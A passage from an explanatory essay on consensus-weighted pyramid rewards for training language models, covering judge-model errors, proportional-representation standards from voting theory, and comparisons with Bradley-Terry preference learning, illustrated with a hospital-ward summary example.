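| None (untrained model) | 0.266 | 1,610 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.208 | 4,742 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.296 | 3,869 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.310 | 3,016 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.317 | 4,260 |
| GPT-4o mini, with a length penalty | 0.314 | 1,815 |

With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, 97% of the responses reached the test's length limit of about 4,000 characters, which may partly explain the low score. With GPT-4o mini, a length penalty cut the average response by more than half and the score rose slightly, so the extra length wasn't helping. Part of the growth in length probably comes from the reward formula, and part from the fact that judge models tend to score long answers higher.

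A length penalty brings back the problem of choosing what to leave out. *SUMONE* (2026), which trains a model to summarize an AI agent's history, subtracts a penalty proportional to the summary's length. Suppose a developer does the same for the ward, with a penalty of 0.10 per fact. A budget fact adds 3/25, or 0.12, so including it raises the score. A patient fact adds 2/25, or 0.08, so including it lowers the score. The best response then has the closure, all four budget facts and no patient facts. If the penalty is 0.07 per fact instead, the best response has all nine facts. A small change in the penalty decides whether the model mentions patients at all, even though the weights stay the same.

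### When the judge makes mistakes

GRPO magnifies a judge's mistakes in the same way. Suppose four responses all contain the closure and the budget facts, but the judge misses one budget fact in the fourth. The totals are 17, 17, 17 and 14, so the advantages are +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the fourth, although all four are equally good. Random mistakes like this mostly cancel out over many prompts, but mistakes that affect one kind of content more than another don't.

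*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that such differences change the criteria's effective weights. Fan, Wu and colleagues define a criterion's gain as the judge's average score for responses that meet it minus the average for responses that don't. The criterion's effective weight in the reward is its assigned weight times its gain. When one small judge model gave yes-or-no verdicts, the average gain was 0.71 out of a perfect 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.37 across criteria.

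Suppose the judge's gain is 0.9 for the budget facts, which contain clear figures, and 0.6 for the patient facts. Their effective weights are 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 and 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Replacing a budget fact with a patient fact then lowers the score by 1.5 points instead of 1. If the gains are reversed, both kinds of fact have an effective weight of 1.8, and the swap doesn't change the score. The number of people who chose a fact may therefore matter less than how easily the judge recognizes it.

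Equalizing the gains can make the rankings less accurate. When Fan and colleagues did this using the correct labels, the share of groups that the judge's graded scores ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gain also enlarges the random error in that criterion's scores. They had more success limiting how much any one criterion can contribute to the difference between two responses.

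Judges also disagree with one another. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash applied 931 criteria to research reports by three AI systems and gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time. They disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts on critical analysis, but only 14% to 15% of those on listing items or going into depth. This suggests that a training reward will be more reliable for plain facts than for points that take judgment to recognize.

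Even a single judge may give different verdicts on the same criterion for the same response. Yin and colleagues had a judge check every criterion five times for each response. On HealthBench, criteria with unstable verdicts made up more than 40% of the training signal. Making the judge always choose its most probable answer made the verdicts more stable, but agreement with human experts fell by more than 15%.

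Their method keeps a criterion only if the real differences between responses are probably at least as large as the noise left after averaging the five verdicts. Compared with averaging alone, this raised the average score over five test sets from 30.62 to 33.71 for a small model and from 43.85 to 47.51 for a larger one. But a criterion such as "takes the patients' worries seriously" probably gets less stable verdicts than "mentions the £2 million saving", so a filter like this could remove it more often. Yin and colleagues let developers protect chosen criteria from removal.

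The choice of judge affects the trained model about as much as training does. In Liu and colleagues' main test, models trained with the five judges scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, while the untrained model scored 0.257. Averaging the ratings of two judges gave 0.307, worse than the better of the two alone. When the researchers also ignored the roughly 5% of responses on which the two judges disagreed most, the score rose to 0.347. Their best combination of methods reached 0.364.

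### Meeting a criterion and deserving a place in the rubric

Almost all of this disagreement is about whether a response meets a criterion, rather than whether the criterion should count or for how much. The same is true of the disagreement among the physicians whose verdicts Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed. Liu and colleagues' ratings may mix the two questions slightly, because each judge had to weigh the criteria to give one overall rating, but their judges were all models that had read the same rubric.

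Agreement that a behavior matters doesn't guarantee agreement on whether a response shows it, or vice versa. Physicians strongly agreed that the 34 behaviors in HealthBench's consensus version matter. Yet when Inspect Evals ran OpenAI's o1 model on 250 conversations from that version with GPT-4o mini as the judge, it measured an error rate of 20%, compared with 8% in the original study, which used GPT-4.1 as the judge. Other differences between the two tests may explain part of the gap. Two judges could also agree perfectly on which responses mention waiting times while the five people in the ward example remain split three to two over whether an answer needs to mention them.

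A better judge can increase the pressure against the less popular facts. Suppose again that half of the responses have a total weight of 17 and half have 16, and that the judge's mistakes add random variation with a standard deviation of 1.5. The overall standard deviation is √(0.5² + 1.5²), or 1.58, so the average advantages of the two halves differ by 1/1.58, or 0.63. With a perfect judge, they differ by 1/0.5, or 2. Removing the judge's mistakes makes training follow the weights more closely, so if the weights undervalue the patient facts, the pressure against those facts roughly triples.

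## Does weighting by consensus suppress legitimate minority judgments?

Consensus weighting can exclude a sound minority view from a text when the majority's choices fill the available space. Leaving out a fact that few people chose is sometimes right, because they may have chosen it by mistake, but the count alone can't show whether they did. Existing models' summaries represent unusual opinions slightly less well than common ones, though consensus weighting may not be the reason.

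### Adding up facts or adding up people

The weight of a fact is the number of people who included it, so there are two ways to work out a text's total weight. One is to add up the weights of the facts in the text. The other is to go through the references one at a time, count how many of each reference's facts the text contains, and add up those counts. In symbols, let aᵣᵢ be 1 if reference r expresses unit i and 0 if it doesn't, and let cᵢ(y) be 1 if text y expresses unit i and 0 if it doesn't. Then

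D(y) = Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ(y) = Σᵢ Σᵣ aᵣᵢcᵢ(y) = Σᵣ Σᵢ aᵣᵢcᵢ(y)

The inner sum at the end is the text's coverage of reference r, so the total weight is the text's coverage summed over all the references. Among texts of the same size, the one with the highest total coverage has the highest pyramid score, whether that coverage is spread evenly across the references or concentrated in a few. Averaging coverage over the references gives the same ranking, since it only changes the scale.

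In the hospital ward example, three people listed the closure (a) and four budget facts (p, q, r and s), and two listed the closure and four patient facts (t, u, v and w). The table shows how many of their own facts each person finds in each of five texts.

| Facts in the text | Each of the three budget writers | Each of the two patient writers | Total weight | Pyramid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
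| a, p, q, r, s | 5 | 1 | 17 | 1.00 |
| a, p, q, r, t | 4 | 2 | 16 | 0.94 |
| a, p, q, t, u | 3 | 3 | 15 | 0.88 |
| a, p, t, u, v | 2 | 4 | 14 | 0.82 |
| a, t, u, v, w | 1 | 5 | 13 | 0.76 |

Every time a patient fact replaces a budget fact, three people lose one fact each and two people gain one each, so the total falls by 1. The text in the middle row gives everyone three of their five facts, but it scores lower than the text in the top row, which gives two people only one of theirs.

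The two ways of counting match only if the weights are plain counts. If a developer squares the counts, a fact that three people chose gets a weight of 9, or 3 per person, while a fact that two people chose gets 4, or 2 per person. A person's choice then counts for more when more people share it. If every fact has the same weight, each supporter of a popular fact adds less than each supporter of a rare one.

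### An election for places in the text

Choosing the best text of a fixed size is like electing a committee, with facts as the candidates, references as the ballots, and the text as the winning committee. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) describes the simplest way to run such an election, approval voting. Each voter approves as many candidates as they like, each approval is worth one point, and the k candidates with the most points win. A candidate's points equal the fact's pyramid weight, and the winning committee's total equals Max in the pyramid formula.

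Approval voting works well for electing one person, but it can shut out a large minority when there are several seats. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, 51% of the voters approve the same k candidates and everyone else approves a completely different set, so the 51% win all k seats.

References usually have about the same length limit as the text, so each ballot lists roughly as many facts as there are places. This is block voting, in which each voter has as many votes as there are seats and the candidates with the most votes win. A majority that votes together can take every contested seat. In the ward example, the closure gets one place because everyone chose it, and the three budget writers' choices fill the other four.

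A longer text doesn't help the minority if the references get longer too. Suppose each person lists ten facts, the two groups still agree only on the closure, and the text also has ten facts. The best-scoring text has the closure and nine budget facts, so the closure is still the only fact from the patient writers' lists, and it is now one fact out of ten. The patient writers do better if the text is longer than the references. With the original lists of five facts and a text of six, the closure and the four budget facts fill five places, and the sixth goes to a patient fact.

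### What a group of writers is owed

The best-scoring text favors the majority. Whether that is unfair to the minority depends on how much of the text a minority should get. Voting theorists have proposed several standards for this, all based on the idea that if n voters fill k seats, a group of n/k voters is large enough to deserve one seat. The table gives three of these standards, following *Proportional Representation in Approval-based Committee Voting and Beyond* (Aziz, 2018). In the table, ℓ is any whole number from 1 to k.

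| Standard | Which groups have a claim | What the committee must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Justified representation | At least n/k voters who all approve some candidate in common | At least one winner whom someone in the group approves |
| Proportional justified representation | At least ℓ × n/k voters who all approve the same ℓ candidates | At least ℓ winners whom someone in the group approves |
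| Extended justified representation | The same groups as in the row above | At least one person in the group who approves ℓ winners |

The standards get stricter from top to bottom. Suppose two voters deserve two seats, and the committee contains one candidate whom only the first voter approves and one whom only the second approves. This committee meets the proportional standard, because the voters have two approved winners between them, but it fails the extended standard, because neither voter approves two winners.

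In the ward example, n and k are both 5, so one person deserves one fact and two people who agree deserve two. The patient writers agree on all five of their facts, but the best-scoring text includes only one of them, the closure. This satisfies justified representation only because everyone chose the closure, and it fails both stricter standards. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) makes a similar point about choosing seven opinions to represent a discussion. Two very popular opinions may be enough to satisfy justified representation, which leaves the other five places with no fairness requirement.

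Replacing one budget fact with a patient fact satisfies all three standards and lowers the pyramid score from 1.00 to 0.94. The text that gives everyone three facts also passes. A text with three patient facts fails because the budget writers deserve three facts and get only two. Proportional representation would therefore lower the pyramid score only slightly here, but the score is still highest for the text that leaves out the patients.

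A text can meet these standards and still be bad. A text with three budget facts, two patient facts and no closure satisfies even the extended standard, although all five people listed the closure. A newer version called EJR+ rules this out. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (Boehmer, Kreisel and Peters, 2026) defines it by looking at each candidate who was not elected. If a group of that candidate's supporters is large enough to deserve ℓ seats, at least one of them must already approve ℓ winners. All five people support the closure, so they deserve five places, but none of them listed five of the facts in the text. The text with four budget facts also fails EJR+, while the texts with one or two patient facts still pass. According to *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (2026), no stronger standard is known to always have a committee that meets it.

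### The case against consensus weighting

The charge that consensus weighting suppresses legitimate minority judgments depends on five claims:

1. Some people who disagree with the majority about what matters have sound reasons.
2. These people tend to choose the same facts as one another.
3. When space is limited, the best-scoring text leaves those facts out.
4. A model that trains on the score learns to write texts like that.
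5. The low count isn't a good enough reason to leave the facts out.

Examples like Ben's summary are enough to support the claim about sound reasons, but the claim that minorities agree among themselves is less certain. Passonneau and Nenkova note that van Halteren and Teufel's 50 summaries did not fall into distinct groups. If people agree on one fact and disagree on the next, everyone loses some of their choices but nobody loses nearly all of them. The pyramid for Philippine Airlines gives a sense of the average loss. An ideal text with 15 units has a total weight of 40, so the four writers would find an average of 10 of those units in their own summaries. But an average can hide a large loss for one person. In the ward example, people find an average of 3.4 of the five facts, but the patient writers find only one.

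The ward example is therefore close to a worst case. Groups like these seem more likely to form when disagreements have a common cause, such as different values or intended readers, than when people run out of space and make close calls. The finding about the 50 summaries is also limited because it concerns a single news report.

Supporters of consensus weighting can answer the third claim by pointing out that a low weight is still more than zero. A patient fact adds 2 to the total, so a text that mentions waiting times scores higher than an otherwise identical text with something irrelevant in the same place. The score therefore doesn't penalize minority content as such. But if the majority's facts fill the available space, the highest-scoring text contains no patient facts, even though each one would have earned credit. The reply works better when a text can be longer than the references.

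Whether a model learns to produce the best-scoring text depends on how developers train it. GRPO can amplify small score differences, but nobody seems to have measured how far training on a pyramid built from human references moves a model toward the facts most references include.

### Is a low count a good reason to leave something out?

Counting how many writers make a claim filters out individual writers' mistakes, but a developer can also check claims against the source. Checking catches false claims without removing true ones that few writers mentioned. It also catches mistakes that several writers share, which a count would reward.

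A low count in a small pyramid can also be an accident, since a fact that looks like a minority choice among three or four writers may prove popular among more. Nenkova and Passonneau describe a summary about Philippine Airlines that scored 0.76 against three other summaries but 0.52 against nine. The summary left out four facts that had relatively low weights in the smaller pyramid but high weights in the larger one. These included the collapse of the airline's talks with Cathay Pacific and President Estrada's role in ending the shutdown.

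Another reply is that the budget writers may not have objected to the patient facts they left out. This weakens the idea that a majority has overruled a minority, but it also weakens the case for the low weights, because leaving a fact out is weak evidence about whether it matters. Likewise, if the patient writers would have accepted a text about the budget, getting only one of their own facts is a smaller loss than it seems. The voting standards assume that each ballot lists everything a voter approves, but a reference lists only what fits. If all five people approve all nine facts, every text of five facts meets every standard in the table.

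The best defense of consensus weighting is probably that it gives readers the most of what they want. Suppose the readers have the same interests as the writers, and each fact on a reader's list is worth the same to that reader. Then the text with four budget facts does more good in total than any other text of the same length. Each swap takes a fact from three people and gives one to two, and it isn't obvious why the two should prevail.

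This defense relies heavily on every fact being worth the same. A reader who already knows four facts about the budget may not gain much from a fifth, while someone worried about a relative may gain a lot from learning that patients have to move by March. If so, replacing one budget fact with the fact about the move could do more good than harm, even though it lowers the total weight. Proportional approval voting reflects this by giving less credit for each additional fact from the same person's list. But a reader who needs a full account of the hospital's finances may benefit from all four budget facts.

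Finally, Nenkova and colleagues designed the method to compare summarizers, not to represent people. Passonneau and Nenkova wanted to rank information in a way that reproduces people's choices, and counting those choices suits that purpose. But a reward influences which facts a model gives readers, so a low weight that hardly matters when comparing systems can matter a great deal in training. This reply therefore defends the method's inventors, but not a developer who uses the score as a reward.

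### An expert, a minority and a careless writer

Suppose five doctors answer the question about taking ibuprofen for back pain, and each includes five facts. All of them give the maximum dose, recommend taking ibuprofen with food, mention stomach bleeding and explain when to see a doctor. Four also warn against combining ibuprofen with aspirin. The fifth, a kidney specialist, warns about kidney disease instead. If each fact is weighted by the number of doctors who include it, the best five-fact answer has a total weight of 24. Replacing the aspirin warning with the kidney warning lowers the total to 21 and the score from 1.00 to 0.88.

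The charge of suppression has some force here, because the specialist may know something the others don't. But proportional representation wouldn't help. It entitles the specialist to one place in a text of five facts, and the specialist already has four, so the best-scoring text meets all the voting standards without the kidney warning. The case for including the warning rests on the specialist's knowledge and the seriousness of the harm, and neither affects the count. The aspirin warning may still deserve the last place, but a developer should decide that by comparing the dangers, not by counting four doctors against one.

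The voting standards fit better when the disagreement is about values. Suppose the two patient writers think a report on a hospital should above all explain what happens to the people who depend on it, and the other three think it should explain how the hospital spends public money. More facts wouldn't settle this, and neither group has more expertise in what readers ought to care about. If the developer accepts both views as reasonable, it is hard to justify giving the two writers only what the other three also wanted.

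A three-to-two split is also weak evidence about what most people want. If 60% of all such writers would choose the patients, a random sample of five still has a 32% chance of including two or fewer who would, and the pyramid would then favor the less common view.

The voting standards can give the wrong answer when a writer is careless. Suppose one of five people opens the wrong file and lists five facts about a school, while the other four list the same five facts about the hospital. The best-scoring text contains the five hospital facts and none about the school. This fails even basic justified representation, because with five people and five places, each person is entitled to one fact. Aziz and colleagues use an election just like this to prove that approval voting can fail their standard whenever there are three or more seats. The lone voter in an election would have a fair complaint,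 but a fact about the school would be a mistake in a report on the hospital, so consensus weighting is right to keep it out.

The kidney warning and each fact about the school have a weight of 1, so no formula that uses only the counts can keep the warning and drop the school facts. To separate them, a developer needs other information, such as the source document, the writers' qualifications or their reasons for including each point.

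### Are minority views lost in real summaries?

A direct test of whether consensus weighting suppresses minority judgments would train two copies of a model on the same references. One copy would weight each point by the number of writers who included it, the other would weight all points equally, and the test would compare how much of each writer's content the two models include. The closest evidence comes from studies of summaries by existing models and algorithms, not models trained on a pyramid. These studies can show that unusual opinions get lost, but not that consensus weighting causes the loss.

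The largest of them, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), collected 300 written opinions from people in the US on each of ten questions, on topics such as tariffs, tipping and health insurance. Eighteen language models summarized the opinions. A smaller model, trained on people's ratings of summaries, then estimated on a scale from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

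To find minority opinions, the researchers grouped the opinions by stance or topic and used software to pick out those in each group whose meaning was most isolated. On average, the summaries scored 0.0364 lower on representing these opinions than on representing the rest. Every model showed a gap, from 0.031 to 0.040. When the researchers picked the same number of opinions at random, the average gap was only 0.0011.

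The ratio is large because the random gap is close to zero, as it should be. It is good evidence that the difference isn't a chance effect of group size, but it doesn't mean the loss is large. The smaller model's scale from 0 to 1 covers eight points of the original rating scale, so a gap of 0.0364 is about 0.3 points on the original scale, where people gave ratings from 1 to 5. For comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models, averaged over four qualities, differed by 0.072.

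Some of this gap is also hard to avoid and may even be desirable. One of the isolated opinions came from someone who uses AI to help ferment kombucha, and a short summary of how AI has changed people's lives can reasonably leave that out. The study doesn't test whether the isolated opinions were well reasoned or how much space a fair summary would give them. The measurement is also uncertain, because the smaller model's estimates of how well a summary represented an opinion correlated at only about 0.5 with people's own ratings. If the model tends to give low scores to opinions unlike most of its training data, part of the gap could come from the scoring rather than the summaries.

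The researchers also asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans, using two questions with 1,000 opinions on each. People who said yes got lower scores than the others, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed their lives. But fewer than 10% of the opinions were the same in the two minorities, those who felt they were in the minority and those whose opinions were actually unusual. Many people in the first group had expressed fairly common doubts, while people in the second often didn't realize their opinions were unusual. A developer who wants to protect minority judgments would have to decide which group to protect, and neither is quite the same as people with a sound but uncommon view of what matters.

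A general measure of similarity may not reveal the loss of minority viewpoints. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier work which found that systems can suppress these viewpoints even when their summaries are similar in meaning.

Boehmer and colleagues used voting methods to check a summary for fairness. They took 75 comments from residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, about how to improve the city, and had an algorithm from 1990 choose ten of them as a summary. They treated every comment as both a candidate and a voter that approved the comments most similar to it in meaning. They also sorted the comments by topic, and the table shows the three topics with the clearest differences.

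| Topic | Share of the 75 comments | Share of the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and transit | 21% | 0% |
| Urban planning and environment | 16% | 50% |
| Education and youth | 9% | 30% |

A proportional summary would have included about two comments on infrastructure and transit. This one included none. The summary is badly unbalanced, but a majority did not crowd out a minority, since the two topics that took too much space each had fewer comments than infrastructure and transit. Giving more weight to popular topics might have made the summary fairer.

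To measure influence, Boehmer and colleagues gave each voter an imaginary budget. Each comment in the summary costs 1, and the voters who approve it share the cost. If everyone had equal influence, each budget would be 10/75, or 0.13. With two of their methods, comments on infrastructure had an average budget of 0.12, while those on the two overrepresented topics averaged between 0.25 and 0.36. The budgets include money that voters had no way to spend, so a figure close to 0.13 doesn't mean that the summary covered their concerns. A third method found nearly equal budgets for everyone, so the result depends partly on the method. Boehmer and colleagues present the test only as a proof of concept and note that some approvals their software inferred looked wrong.

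Models can also leave people out for reasons unrelated to how many others agree with them. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five language models summarize European Parliament debates. The models tended to leave out speeches from the middle of a debate. They were also less accurate in representing people who spoke languages other than English, and better at including speakers from left-of-centre parties. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention didn't help. Summarizing each speech separately before combining them reduced the effect of speaking order, but differences between parties and languages remained. If a model leaves out minority views after training on a pyramid, the developer should therefore check whether it also did so before training.

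## How does it compare with learning from pairwise preferences?

A developer can show people two responses and ask which is better, instead of asking them to write references. Both methods turn many people's judgments into one score per response and usually favor what the majority wants. Comparisons are cheaper, and they cover qualities that a pyramid leaves out, such as clarity and tone. But a choice between two responses gives little information about how much a person cares, so a majority that barely cares can outvote a minority with a lot at stake.

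### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response y a score r(y). It assumes that the chance of someone preferring y to another response z depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y beats z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 wins 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 wins 95%. To find the scores, the developer minimizes the loss

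L = Σ log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

where the sum runs over all the comparisons. A comparison adds 0.05 to the loss if the chosen response leads by 3, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 3.05 if the chosen response trails by 3. In practice, the reward model is a neural network that reads the prompt and the response and outputs the score, so it can also score responses that nobody has compared.

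### Why the fitted scores follow a Borda count

When people disagree, no single set of scores can match everyone's choices, so the fit has to strike some balance between them. In an idealized case, we can say exactly which balance. Suppose the developer has so many comparisons that they know P(y beats z) for every pair of responses, and suppose every response can take any score. The fitted scores then rank the responses by their Borda count, which is the average chance of beating a response z drawn at random from the same pool:

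Borda(y) = average over z of P(y beats z)

The proof is short. At the lowest point of the loss, a small change in r(y) makes no difference. Apart from a positive factor, the effect of raising r(y) slightly is the average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y beats z). Setting this to zero gives

Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

So the fitted model correctly predicts each response's average win rate, even if it is wrong about individual pairs. The right-hand side is the same strictly increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

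The hospital ward example illustrates the theorem. Suppose the five writers compare three texts in pairs, and each always picks the one that contains more of the facts they listed.

| Text | Beats budget text | Beats mixed text | Beats patient text | Borda count | Fitted score | Pyramid total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget only (a, p, q, r, s) | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | +0.27 | 17 |
| Mixed (a, p, q, t, u) | 40% | – | 60% | 0.50 | 0 | 15 |
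| Patients only (a, t, u, v, w) | 40% | 40% | – | 0.40 | −0.27 | 13 |

The fitted model predicts that the budget text beats the mixed text 57% of the time and the patient text 63% of the time. Both figures are wrong, but their average is the correct 60%. The model ranks the texts in the same order as the pyramid does, so switching to comparisons doesn't help the two patient writers here.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the proof to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did several later writers, all assuming that the Bradley–Terry formula had generated the choices. Lowell Anderson and colleagues stated the result in nearly its present form in 2009. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied it to the reward models behind chatbots. They use the term "hidden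 context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who made each choice. In their version of the theorem, the fitted scores average over hidden context by Borda count.

Developers often ask several people about each pair and keep only the majority's answer, so a 51–49 split counts as much as a unanimous choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that fitting scores to these majority labels produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote.

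### A case where the two methods disagree

Suppose the five writers compare two other texts about the ward. Text A contains the closure, two budget facts (p and q) and two harmless facts that nobody listed. Text B contains the closure, one budget fact (p) and three patient facts (t, u and v). The table shows how many of the facts each writer listed appear in each text, and how often each writer would choose A.

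| | Each of the three budget writers | Each of the two patient writers | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own facts in A | 3 | 1 | 11 in total |
| Own facts in B | 2 | 4 | 14 in total |
| Choose A if choices are firm | 100% | 0% | 60% on average |
| Choose A if choices are noisy | 73% | 5% | 46% on average |

B has the higher pyramid score, 14/17 against 11/17. But if each writer always picks the text with more of their own facts, A wins by three votes to two, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes gives A the higher reward. Each vote counts the same, although the budget writers prefer A by one fact and the patient writers prefer B by three. The pyramid score reflects the size of these preferences because it adds up every writer's coverage.

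The last row assumes that choices are noisy and follow the logistic formula, with coverage as each person's score for a text. A budget writer picks A with probability σ(3 − 2), or 73%, and a patient writer with probability σ(1 − 4), or 5%. The average is (3 × 0.731 + 2 × 0.047)/5, or 46%, so B wins. Noise helps the patient writers because people with weaker preferences choose the other text more often. Strong preferences still count for less than their full strength because the logistic curve flattens. A one-fact lead moves the probability 23 points away from 50%, and a three-fact lead moves it 45 points, about twice as far instead of three times.

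B's win also depends on the choices being noisy enough. If people choose the option with a one-fact lead more than about 83% of the time, A wins again. More careful annotators can therefore produce a worse outcome for the minority.

The example assumes that coverage measures how much each person values a text, that every fact on a person's list is worth the same to them, and that nothing else about the texts matters. The pyramid score depends on much the same assumptions, so we should expect it to do well here. If the patient writers would have been happy with text A too, three votes to two might be the fairer result.

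### Strong preferences held by a few people

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a chatbot to help high school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and would prefer other content. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which slightly improves its answers for most students but badly harms those who need the money.

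Suppose the information is worth −1 to 80% of students and +10 to the other 20%. Including it raises the average value by 1.2, but it loses by 80% to 20% if every student always votes for the version they prefer.

A pyramid would solve only part of this problem. If the students wrote references, perhaps one in five would mention the grant, so it would have a low weight and could easily drop out of a short answer. Coverage can show that a person cares about four facts instead of one, but not that one of them matters ten times as much as the others. The pyramid's one advantage is that mentioning the grant would never lower the total, whereas in a comparison the majority can vote against a response for mentioning it.

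Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking of responses by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also identify conditions under which ordinary preference learning does recover it, such as when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The Pell Grant violates these conditions, since students differ much more about it than about most advice. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

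A reward model can predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. One version outputs an average and a variance, and another gives probabilities for a fixed set of scores. A wide range means that hidden context, such as the standard a person used to judge, probably affects the response's value. Researchers tested this on a dataset in which some people had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, without telling the model who had used which standard. The observed text explained 53% of the variation in the average-and-variance model's scores when it trained on this mixed data, compared with 89% when it trained only on the helpfulness choices and 77% when it trained only on the harmlessness choices.

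They then used the predicted ranges to guard against jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate in the table is how often the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. "Low end" means the score was the 1st percentile of the predicted range.

| Reward model trained on both kinds of choice | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
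|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley–Terry | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and variance, using the average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and variance, using the low end | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of scores, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range helped only once the developer used it. Using the low end makes sense for safety, because an answer that is very bad by one standard shouldn't pass by being good on another. It's less clearly right for disagreements about content. A text about patients that some readers love and others find useless also has a wide range, so using the low end would push the model toward answers that no one strongly dislikes.

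### How much value comparisons can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far a method can fall short of giving people what they value. It assumes each person assigns each response a value between 0 and 1. A method's distortion is the worst case, over all possible populations, of the highest average value any response could provide divided by the average value of what the method chooses. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means people may get only half the value they could have had.

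The result depends on β, which describes how firmly people choose. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

| β | How often a person picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion that any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.66 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

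The limit rises with β because people's choices carry less information about how strongly they feel as those choices become more consistent. This is also why firm choices hurt the patient writers. When choices are completely firm, the worst case also grows with the number of possible responses.

For large β, standard preference training has a distortion of at least about β, twice this minimum. If training must also keep the model close to its earlier version, as it usually does, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues show that a method based on maximal lotteries, which chooses a probability distribution over responses instead of a single winner, reaches the minimum.

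These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. If we rescale coverage to run from 0 to 1 by dividing it by five, the noisy choices between texts A and B correspond to a β of 5. Choosing A instead of B gives a ratio of 14/11, or 1.27, well below the limit of 2.53. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) ran a test with people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The maximal-lottery method had an average distortion of 1.28 for the group it served worst. Letting the choice of coffee depend on a person's group lowered this to 1.08.

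Learning from pairwise preferences can lead to a worse result even when people don't disagree. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider a model that has to use the same strategy for prompts it can't tell apart, so the prompts act as voters. In one of their examples, the strategy with the highest total value isn't the best for any single prompt, and the Borda count picks a different one. They prove that, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, any training method can fall short of the best achievable result by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

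A pyramid avoids this kind of loss if people value coverage, because it adds up the values directly. It can still lose value if people care mainly about one fact or about how well the text reads, and these theorems don't quantify that loss.

### Objections, copies and cost

The table compares the two methods in their standard forms.

| | Pyramid of references | Pairwise preferences |
|---|---|---|
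| What each person provides | A full answer | A choice between two responses |
| Strength of preference | Shows partly, in the number of a person's facts that a text covers | Shows partly in noisy choices, not at all in firm ones |
| Objections to content | A writer can only leave it out | A person can choose the response without it |
| Clarity, tone and format | Don't count | Count, but mixed up with content |
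| Duplicates | Splitting a fact into two units raises its value | Near-copies of a response can change the ranking |
| A response that everyone prefers | Scores higher if it covers more of everyone's facts | Scores higher if each response can take any score |
| New prompts | Need new references | The reward model can score responses to them |

A major advantage of comparisons is that people can object to what a response says. Suppose a response repeats text B but adds the false claim that the ward has already shut. The addition doesn't change the modified pyramid score, but people who notice the mistake will choose the original text B. However, *Diverging Preferences* reports that errors can be hard to detect and that people judge their seriousness differently.

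Like votes on a fixed list of nuggets, comparisons also limit people to existing options, in this case responses that a model has already written. If no response mentions patients, comparisons can't reveal that two people in five want to read about them. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, note that each person sees only a few of the possible responses, while voters in an election usually know all the candidates.

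Adding a near-copy of a response can change the winner of a Borda count, because the count depends on which other responses are in the pool. Suppose each writer always picks the response they prefer, A beats B by 60% to 40%, and someone adds a copy of B with one clumsy sentence. Everyone likes the copy slightly less than B. A wins 60% of its comparisons against both, for a Borda count of 0.60. B wins 40% against A and 100% against its copy, which average to 0.70, so B moves into first place even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The Copeland rule would still choose A, which wins both of its majority contests.

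This matters for language models because they often write the same answer in many slightly different ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbors, but someone has to decide what counts as close. A pyramid score doesn't depend on the other responses, but it is sensitive to how annotators divide the content. If they split "the closure will save £2 million a year" into the saving and its amount, each part has a weight of 3. Text A's score then rises from 11 to 14, equal to B's.

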